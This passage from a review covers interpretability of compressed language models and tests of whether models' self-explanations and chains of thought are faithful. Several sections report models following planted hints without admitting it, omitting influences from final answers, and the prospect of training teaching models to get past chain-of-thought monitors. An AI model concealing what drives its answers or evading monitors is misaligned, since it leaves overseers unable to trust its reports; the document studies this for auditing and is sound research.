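Methods that use relevance scores to choose which parts of a network to remove or round are designed to produce a small, accurate model. They do not require its explanations to resemble the original's.

Soroush, Raji and Ghavami (2025), in *Compressing Deep Neural Networks Using Explainable AI*, use LRP in this way. They remove every filter with a zero or negative score, then split the remaining filters in each layer at the median score. The more relevant half gets more bits per weight, typically 16 instead of 8. On an artificial dataset with four classes, this shrank a small network from 8 to 1.2 megabytes and lowered its accuracy from 94.1% to 90.5%. Giving every remaining weight 8 bits produced a smaller file, 0.82 megabytes, with nearly the same accuracy, 90.1%.

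A part with a negative relevance score can still be important, because the score can mean that the part counts against the answer, as the missed payment did in the lender's model. Deleting such parts could remove the evidence that stops a model from approving the wrong applicant. Soroush and colleagues measured only accuracy and size, so their results do not show whether the compressed network's explanations changed or remained faithful.

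## Finding interpretable features inside compressed language models

Attributions score the words in a language model's input. An auditor can also look inside the model for features, which are patterns of internal activity that match something a person can name, such as French text or medical terms. If a team finds features in the original model but deploys a compressed one, the audit applies to the deployed model only if those features are still present and function the same way.

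### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each token, a layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B produces a list of 2,304 activations. Individual activations rarely have a clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has activations, so each activation helps represent many features.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to pull them apart. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give its standard form, which comes to this:

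features: h = σ(Ex + b)

reconstruction: x̂ = Dh + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ |hⱼ|

The encoder E turns the activations x into a much longer list h, with one number per feature, and σ sets most of these to zero. The decoder D rebuilds x by adding the directions of the active features, each scaled by its activity. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild x from a few features at a time.

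This loss does not require a feature to mean anything. A person or another language model has to read the texts on which a feature is most active and write a label for it. Korznikov and colleagues also showed, in tests on artificial activity, that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well and still miss most of the true features.

The encoder and the feature labels come from the original model's activations. Compression changes those activations, so a feature labelled "medical terms" may respond to different text in the compressed model or stop responding at all.

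### Reading both models with one autoencoder

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured how much this happens in Gemma-2-2B and in Pythia-70M, a model with about a thirtieth of the parameters. For Gemma, the procedure was:

1. Run the original on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and record the activity after layer 12.
2. Round the weights and run the model again on the same tokens.
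3. Feed both recordings to the same public autoencoder, trained on the original, which has 16,384 features.
4. Take the 7,144 features that were active on more than one token in a thousand, and calculate the Pearson correlation between each one's activity before and after rounding.

Features with a correlation above 0.9 "survived", those from 0.5 to 0.9 were "degraded", and those below 0.5 were "damaged". Duan compared these results with perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones.

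| Bits | Change in perplexity, Gemma | Survived | Degraded | Damaged | Survived, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | 98.3% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | 86.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | 62.4% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | 38.0% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | 14.5% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's predictions improved while almost a fifth of its features degraded. A team that chose its settings by perplexity alone would have seen no reason to repeat the audit.

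The improvement may result from how the evaluation was set up. The original Gemma had a perplexity of 459, against 68 for the far smaller Pythia. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the two models split text into tokens differently and Gemma was given shorter blocks, but a model that predicts this badly is a poor baseline. With more context, Gemma's perplexity fell to 46, and rounding to 7 bits still lowered it. The broader finding doesn't depend on the improvement, because at 6 bits perplexity barely changed while half the features fell below the threshold.

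That threshold is a convention, and the percentages are sensitive to it. At 6 bits, Gemma's median correlation was 0.903, so many features were close to the threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features would survive with a threshold of 0.8, 62% with 0.9 and 44% with 0.95.

The choice of layer matters even more. Duan repeated the Pythia test two layers earlier, where 99.95% of features survived at 6 bits and 94.7% at 5 bits. These figures suggest that survival depends on the layer, although Duan takes the second test as a sign that the result is not specific to one place in the network. Rounding errors probably build up from layer to layer, so an audit of early features may transfer to the compressed model even when an audit of later ones does not.

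Duan also used the simplest rounding scheme, with one scale s for all the weights feeding each unit, and did not try to reduce the rounding errors. Deployed models are usually rounded more carefully, so the 4-bit row probably shows worse results than a good 4-bit release would.

### What a degraded reading means

Features with a weak signal were the most likely to degrade. Of the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peak activity, 5% survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. To see why, suppose the encoder outputs only the part of a reading that exceeds 1, and rounding shifts the readings on four words by 0.3, −0.2, 0 and 0.1.

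| Feature | Readings, original | Activity, original | Activity, compressed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.8, 1.3, 0.9, 1.4 | 0, 0.3, 0, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Strong | 0.8, 4.0, 0.9, 5.0 | 0, 3.0, 0, 4.0 | 0.1, 2.8, 0, 4.1 | 0.998 |

The disturbance is the same, but the weak feature counts as degraded and the strong one survives. The cut-off at 1 is part of the autoencoder, not the language model. The difference between a reading of 0.9 and one of 1.1 may have no effect on the model's later layers.

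A low correlation can therefore come from the fixed autoencoder rather than from any loss of function in the model. This is especially likely if the model is trained further after compression, as pruned and distilled models usually are. Training may shift a concept to a slightly different direction, and the later layers can learn to use the new direction while the old encoder still measures the old one. Duan's models were not trained after compression, so their later layers could not adapt in this way.

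A high correlation can also mislead. If rounding halved a feature's activity on every token, the correlation would still be 1, although the feature would have half its former effect. Only an intervention can show whether a feature still affects the output as it did before, such as switching it off in both models and comparing how their outputs change. Duan did not do this but names it as the next step.

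### Training a new autoencoder

The alternative is to train a new autoencoder on the compressed model and check whether it learns the same features. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) did this for three pruned models with 1 to 2 billion parameters in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. They counted a feature as surviving if its direction and one in the new autoencoder were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

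They compared magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, with Wanda, which multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the smallest products. With 30% of the weights removed, 79% of Gemma-2-2B's features survived Wanda and 21% survived magnitude pruning. For Gemma 3 1B, 67% survived Wanda and 52% survived magnitude pruning, even though the Wanda version had worse perplexity (822 against 333), so perplexity was again a poor guide to how well features survived.

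Borobia and colleagues' most surprising result is that rarely active features survived compression best. In Gemma 3, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived 30% magnitude pruning, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. The researchers suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many features share.

How the autoencoders were trained may explain part of this. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting weights shared fewer than 4% of their features, compared with 67% for an original model and its pruned version. The comparisons across models used one seed, so both autoencoders probably began with identical weights, which could explain the higher overlap. A rarely active feature gets few updates in training and may stay near its starting point in both. But Duan also found that frequent features were more vulnerable, without training any new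 autoencoders, so the pattern is probably not just an artefact of training.

Borobia and colleagues then tested whether surviving features have a larger effect on the model's output. They took the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features, switched each one off and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The two groups had almost identical effects, 0.695 and 0.696 in the unpruned Gemma 3, and never differed by more than 1.2%. They conclude that a feature's survival does not predict its causal importance.

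This conclusion may be right, but the test is weak. At most 64 of the 9,216 features are active on any token, so switching off a single one should usually change very little. The large and nearly constant effects probably come from replacing the layer's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The reconstruction misses about 37% of the variation, and that error would affect both groups equally and could hide any difference between them. Inserting the reconstruction with every feature left on would show how much of the effect comes from the reconstruction alone.

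### Can a team keep the old autoencoder?

Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so teams would like to reuse the original after compressing a model. Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with the pruning method Wanda and found that the original autoencoders worked only slightly worse than newly trained ones. Borobia and colleagues also recommend keeping the original autoencoder for models pruned with Wanda. For Gemma 3, the share of activity that the original autoencoder failed to reconstruct rose only from 1.1% to 2.4% when half the weights were removed.

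However, that pruned Gemma 3 had a perplexity of 34,020, compared with 64 for the original. It could hardly predict text, yet the old autoencoder still reconstructed almost 98% of its activity. Good reconstruction therefore shows that the activity has roughly the same shape, not that the features keep their meaning or that the model still works.

A team that relies on only a few features in its audit can check them directly. It can compare their activity in the original and compressed models on the same text, read the passages that activate them most in the compressed model, and switch them off there to see whether the model's behaviour changes as it did in the original.

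### Milder results for neurons

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) found that quantisation caused no drastic change in neurons, the network's own units. They quantised models with up to 7 billion parameters to 8 and 4 bits, using a standard tool rather than simple rounding. Among other measures, they counted dead neurons, whose activity stays near zero on every input. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at full precision and 23.43% at 4 bits.

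Other counts changed more. The researchers used integrated gradients to count the neurons that contributed most to the answers in three layers of each model. At 4 bits, this number rose from 974 to 1,166 in Phi-2 and fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B.

These results don't contradict Duan's, because Singh and Sajjad counted neurons without tracking each one. The count stays the same if as many neurons become inactive as become active, just as switched decisions can cancel out in a total. Their data show that quantisation left the overall level of activity intact, but many individual features could still have changed.

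### Larger models

A network's outputs can look normal even when its internals have changed, partly because other parts compensate. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in a task where the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A small set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, retrieves the name Mary. The score is the model's raw value for Mary minus its raw value for John.

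They disabled enough of these heads to remove 0.5 from the score directly, then measured how much of the loss reached the output:

loss at the output = direct loss − compensation

Compensation made up for the whole loss in a model with 410 million parameters, but in one with 12 billion, 0.38 of the 0.5 loss remained. Much of the difference comes from a second group of heads that normally lower the answer's score, but lower it less when the retrieved signal weakens. These heads had been subtracting about 25% of the score in the small model and only about 5% in the large one, so the large model had less to recover when they subtracted less.

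Quantising the retrieval heads to 4 bits had a similar effect. The share of the direct loss that reached the output was 55% in the smallest model and 91% in the largest, with some variation in between.

The experiment compares models with similar internal damage, so it does not show that compression harms larger models more overall. Rounding to the same number of bits may do less internal damage to a larger model. In two of the mid-sized models, rounding the retrieval heads to 4 bits never caused a direct loss of 0.5, no matter how many heads Gupta and colleagues rounded. They also tested only one kind of sentence and left the rest of each model at full precision.

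Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked 27 quantised models to define 429 rare words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, every model with under 2 billion parameters lost 20% to 67% of the definitions it had got right before, while most of those above 3 billion held up well. One small model could no longer define "dirge" but still used it in the sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

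These results also provide behavioural evidence for Duan's warning about perplexity. Perplexity rose by nearly the same amount in two models, 47.6% and 44.7%, but the first lost 43.6% of its definitions and the second only 3.6%.

### Training a model to be readable

Training a model with few connections from the start can also make it easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

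They next searched for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and connections) that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and its circuit has only nine connections:

- One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark.
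- A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
- An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues tested the circuits by intervention. Performance on the task was preserved when they froze everything outside a circuit at its average activity, but fell sharply when they froze only the circuit. They also used the explanations to predict new mistakes. One circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause an error. Very long lists did cause errors, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

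Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of the same ability, and making a model of a given size sparser makes its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to reach the abilities of leading models. They had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the three circuits they explained in full each took about a day of work.

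This is not compression in the usual sense, and it gives no reason to expect that pruning a finished model will make it interpretable. Pruned image models sometimes gave clearer heatmaps, but they had first been trained as dense networks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) similarly reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

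To interpret existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the wrong mark. This method could in principle provide a readable stand-in for a deployed model, but so far they have shown it only for small models and simple tasks.

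### Descriptions in words

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in ordinary English instead of as a list of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced the method to turn the "thoughts" of its model Claude into text. Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe how it works in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives the activations from a single layer and writes a short description of them. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair for a close match. On Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

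The descriptions can be useful leads. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that automated auditors with access to the descriptions did better than other auditors at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

But a close match does not show that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that lists the apologetic words on which the activity occurs, then interprets the activity as a decision to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activations, so a false interpretation could score as well as a true one if the wording were similar. Chain of thought has the same weakness, because training can reward the answer without checking the stated reasons.

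Anthropic's experiments give this argument some support. Its researchers deleted claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction most, but deleting a false claim on a related subject hurt it more than deleting a false claim on an unrelated subject. The score therefore rewards related but false claims as well as true ones. Invented details also did not become rarer during training.

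The argument is a reason not to treat the reconstruction score as a measure of faithfulness. It is a weaker objection to Anthropic's actual practice, because the researchers treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them in other ways. For example, one description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

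Šekrst and Geld accept such tests and propose running them routinely on a sample of claims, but they object that the tests are hardest to do where auditors most need them. For example, if a model's activity is described as a belief that it is being tested, researchers can confirm that the activity differs between tests and real use. But the activity might reflect how artificial the prompts look, and nobody has an independent record of the model's beliefs.

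A verbaliser trained on the original model would probably still write fluent English about a quantised model's activity, even where rounding had changed what that activity does. The mouse test would therefore have to run on the quantised model itself.

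## Testing a language model's own account of its reasoning

Natural language autoencoders need specially trained copies of a model to describe its activations in words. Asking the model why it gave an answer is far easier, but the reply is more text generated by the same model, so it can be fluent and sensible and still misdescribe what the model computed.

### Where a self-explanation comes from

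A language model writes one token at a time by computing a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picking one and adding it to the text. When asked to explain an answer, it generates the explanation in the same way. The model can draw on the activations stored from earlier tokens, so the explanation may contain information about how the answer arose. But no step compares the explanation with the computation it describes, and much of what the model learned about explanations comes from people explaining themselves.

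*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used a kind of lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, along with features that calculate. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and uses the chain as input, so the chain can affect the answer, which a later explanation can't do. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the chain and one that bypasses it. If the second route determines the answer, the chain only justifies that answer, even though the model wrote the chain first.

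### Adding a hint

A hint test plants a known influence in the prompt and checks whether the account mentions it:

1. Ask a question without the hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those accounts say that the hint affected the answer.

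Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. In one version, the correct option in the prompt's example questions was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

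Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, and used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this to 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The models switched their answers 10,276 times in response to five kinds of hint. Young used two systems to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. One was Claude Sonnet 4 alone, and the other searched for keywords and passed only unclear cases to three other models.

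| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

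The choice of judge matters as much as the kind of hint. For the expert hint, the keyword system counted any reasoning that mentioned what the professor believed, while Sonnet judged whether the reasoning depended on it. By Sonnet's count, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and model size explained almost none of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

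Some switches may also have happened by chance. With Young's sixth kind of hint, which only moved the target answer to the first position, the answer switched in 186 of 5,976 runs. If chance alone causes about that many switches, it would account for over a quarter of the 650 in the first row, and there would be no influence to report in those cases.

Users who see only the final answer may learn even less about the hint than these figures suggest. In a rougher keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select one option, which left little room for reasons in the final answer.

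Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of a large computation. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful according to other tests. Allowing more computation for reasoning also made models mention the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

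If a model fails a hint test, its account left out something that changed the answer, though the reasoning in the account may still have contributed. If the model passes, it reports this kind of planted hint. That is little evidence that it would report an influence nobody planted, which it may not even represent as a separate reason.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain

If a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, damaging that reasoning should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks. The model's reasoning averaged about four sentences. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer each time. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence, had the model continue from there and asked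 for an answer.

They plotted how often the answer matched the one from the full chain against how much of the chain remained. The area above this curve is zero if the answer never changes, and a larger area means the answer depends more on the chain.

| Task | Area, chain cut | Area, mistake added | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
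| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed over 60% of the answers to algebra problems but under 10% of the answers to school science questions. On the logic questions, it changed answers without making them more accurate on average.

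Lanham and colleagues also checked two other ways a chain could mislead. When they replaced the chain with a row of dots, they found no gain in accuracy, so the chain's benefit did not come just from extra computing time. When they reworded it, accuracy barely changed, so the useful information was not hidden in the exact phrasing.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models often reason less faithfully. They suspect that a more capable model can reach the answer without writing out its reasoning. If so, a compressed model that has lost some ability may depend more on its written steps, but they did not test compression.

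A chain may be accurate even if altering it leaves the answer unchanged, because the model might solve an easy problem internally by the same method that it writes down. A chain that does affect the answer may still omit a hint that the model used.

Scoring chains of thought by removing single steps can rank unfaithful chains above faithful ones. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared such scores with people's judgements of whether each chain was faithful. A higher score means that the answer depends more on the individual steps, so faithful chains should score higher. But among correct answers, chains judged faithful averaged 0.230, while those judged to be after-the-fact justifications averaged 0.405. A model that has really solved a problem may be able to fill in a missing step, while a justification built around one answer may no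 longer lead to that answer when a step is removed.

Human labels are a doubtful standard of faithfulness. In this dataset, 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers, so the labellers may have been partly marking bad reasoning rather than unfaithfulness. But Angdembay and colleagues also found the reversal when they defined unfaithful chains by adding hints instead of using human labels.

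*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses a different measure and finds no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers, but it does find that less faithful answers tend to be more uncertain. Hua and colleagues found that quantisation changes uncertain responses most often. A team with limited time could therefore start by testing the model's accounts of its uncertain answers.

### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

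Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, propose a test that leaves the prompt's meaning alone. CC-SHAP compares the inputs that contribute to the answer with those that contribute to the explanation:

1. Estimate the Shapley value φⱼ of each input token j for the answer.
2. Turn the values into shares: rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ |φᵢ|.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the shares.
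4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the answer's shares and the explanation's shares.

The score is 1 if both draw on the input in the same proportions. Suppose a lender uses a language model that refuses an application and blames the applicant's debts:

| Input | Share for the answer | Share for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Debts | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Income | 0.2 | 0.3 |

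The CC-SHAP score is 0.53. It is low mainly because the postcode mattered far more for the refusal than for the explanation, so the test also shows which input contributes most to the mismatch.

CC-SHAP doesn't check what the explanation means. The sentence "the postcode played no part" might depend heavily on the postcode in the prompt, which would raise the score even though the sentence is false. A sound explanation could also score below 1 because its wording depends on parts of the prompt that did not affect the decision.

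Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests, including their own, measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether its explanations are faithful. In their view, a model could be consistent while using different internal processes to answer and to explain. They ran the tests on 11 models and found large disagreements between the tests. For Llama 2 7B on one dataset, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 100% on the hint test and 0% on the cutting test because neither change affected its answers.

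CC-SHAP took about four minutes per example. It also needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. A team that runs its own quantised model can get them.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

A good account of a decision should help someone predict what the model would do in a similar case. If the lender's model refused an applicant because of debts, lowering the debts should change the answer, but changing the postcode should not. The tester asks a person or another model to predict the answers to altered questions, with and without the account, and then checks the predictions by putting those questions to the model being tested.

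*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which people found self-explanations very convincing, but the convincing ones were no more useful for predicting the model's behavior. It also warns that people may ignore the explanation and predict from general knowledge. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) addresses this by testing people's predictions before and after they see the explanations.

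Newer results are more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations improved predictions of a model's behaviour for every model it evaluated. It also concluded that models have privileged access, meaning a model's explanations contain information about itself that an outside observer could not have supplied.

Most of this research uses test questions or planted hints. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for unexpected behaviour in replies to everyday prompts. An investigating model then edited each prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.

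In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain some animation code and misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names suggested a range, and the model's answer depended on them more than on the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The models got much better at this, even on hint tests and other prompts unlike those in training. But a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that the models had privileged access to their own workings.

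This doesn't directly contradict *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which examines explanations that models write without this training. Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access in two models with about 8 billion parameters, using yes-or-no predictions. Both results leave open how much a larger model could report about itself.

Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong. Tools that read a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, did not improve predictions either.

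A successful prediction shows that the account captures a pattern in the model's behaviour, but not which internal steps produced that pattern. Anyone who can run the model can also ask it the altered question directly, so a self-explanation is most useful as a source of claims to test.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought: its steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, the chain must include every critical cause, and the reasoning should normally be sound. They argue that current chains often fail and that many researchers ignore this. Of 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, 217 made claims that depend on the chain showing how the model really works, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. These counts are approximate because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts.

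Another result supports a more limited use of chains of thought. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated an experiment that Emmons and colleagues (2025) had run only on Google's Gemini models. The idea is that a model can follow a simple hint without writing about it, but must write down the steps if the hint takes several to decode.

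The study tested eleven models from six families, each on 60 science questions that it could usually answer. The simple hint gave a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. The complex hint gave a rule that the model had to use to work out the wrong answer. Each model's score was how often it followed the hint without mentioning it, minus how often it chose the same answer with no hint.

With the simple hint, this figure ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points, with GPT-5.5 the highest. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, though its complex hint was of a different kind. GPT-5.5's figure fell to 5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints, but it almost always wrote in its chains that it had done so.

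The experiment can't distinguish a model that failed to decode a complex hint from one that decoded it but didn't use it. It also gave the models no reason to hide anything. Dhoot and colleagues warn that this kind of openness might not last if training rewards a model for getting past a monitor.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also supports using chains of thought for monitoring. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought detected properties such as cheating or reliance on a hint much better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Longer chains were more informative. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped, mostly because the model wrote a new chain that revealed more than its answer alone.

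The two positions are compatible, and Barez and colleagues recommend keeping chains for monitoring. A chain can reveal a plan that takes many written steps and still be a poor explanation of a simple decision. A model needs no written calculation to refuse a loan because of a postcode, so a chain can most easily omit this kind of influence. The evidence for monitoring therefore gives little assurance about bias in routine decisions.

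A team also cannot assume that a compressed model needs written steps for the same tasks as the original. Dhoot and colleagues measured this need by how much written steps raised a model's accuracy. When models multiplied large numbers, the gain was at most 12 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but 44 to 56 points for GPT-5.5. If compression makes a model worse at arithmetic without written steps, the model may have to write out more of its work.

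### What quantisation does to self-explanations

Wang and colleagues studied this directly with six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used three methods that round only the weights, to 4 or 8 bits. GPTQ adjusts the weights to reduce rounding errors, AWQ protects the weights that matter most for large activations, and the bitsandbytes software rounds the weights to integers. The models explained their own answers in words and with counterfactual examples.

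On average, quantisation lowered the quality of self-explanations by up to 4.4%, their faithfulness by up to 3.9% and people's ratings of them by up to 8.5%. Each figure is the average drop on the measure that fell most, so individual models could do much worse. The quality scores and ratings measure plausibility. For example, one quality score rewards similarity to explanations that people wrote.

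The table shows some results for explanations in words, on a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model and method | Hint test, original | Hint test, quantised | CC-SHAP, original | CC-SHAP, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, 4-bit GPTQ | 95.6% | 96.4% | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit GPTQ | 90.0% | 41.8% | 0.819 | 0.895 |
| Llama 3 70B, 8-bit integer | 87.0% | 77.0% | 0.741 | 0.628 |
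| Llama 3 70B, 4-bit integer | 87.0% | 83.4% | 0.741 | 0.278 |
| Llama 3 8B, 4-bit integer | 52.6% | 56.6% | 0.742 | 0.776 |

A team that ran only the hint test or only CC-SHAP could have missed a serious problem. For Qwen2.5-14B with 4-bit GPTQ, results collapse on the hint test but improve on CC-SHAP. For Llama 3 70B at 4 bits, CC-SHAP falls sharply while the hint test result hardly changes.

The average is also a poor summary, because most quantised models kept nearly the same score while a few changed a great deal. Across the three datasets, the hint-test score fell by an average of 3.4 points over 28 combinations of model and method. The 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B alone accounts for more than half of that fall. Without it, the average would be about 1.6 points.

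These hint-test scores are not comparable with Young's because Wang and colleagues divide by all explanations, while Young counts only those where the hint changed the answer. In Parcalabescu and Frank's version of the test, a model that ignores the hint passes. If Wang and colleagues scored it the same way, a lower score after quantisation could mean that the model had become easier to sway, even if its explanations were no less open about the hint.

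On average, 8-bit GPTQ was best at preserving task accuracy, AWQ at preserving explanation quality, and 8-bit integer rounding at preserving faithfulness. Using fewer bits did not always make the results worse. Wang and colleagues recommend a larger quantised model over a smaller full-precision one when faithfulness matters. This advice fits the stable results for Qwen2.5-72B better than the results for Llama 3 70B.

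The 48 raters saw explanations from three of the Qwen models and generally preferred those from the full-precision versions. Language models that rated the same explanations mostly agreed with one another but not with the people, so they could not replace human raters. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with some of the same researchers, found that quantisation sometimes raised people's ratings and sometimes lowered them.

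### Distilled models rely more on their chains

Developers often make small reasoning models by training them on chains of thought that a larger model wrote. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested three such models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on commonsense, analytical reasoning and science questions. They asked each model for its answer before it reasoned and again afterwards. The distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

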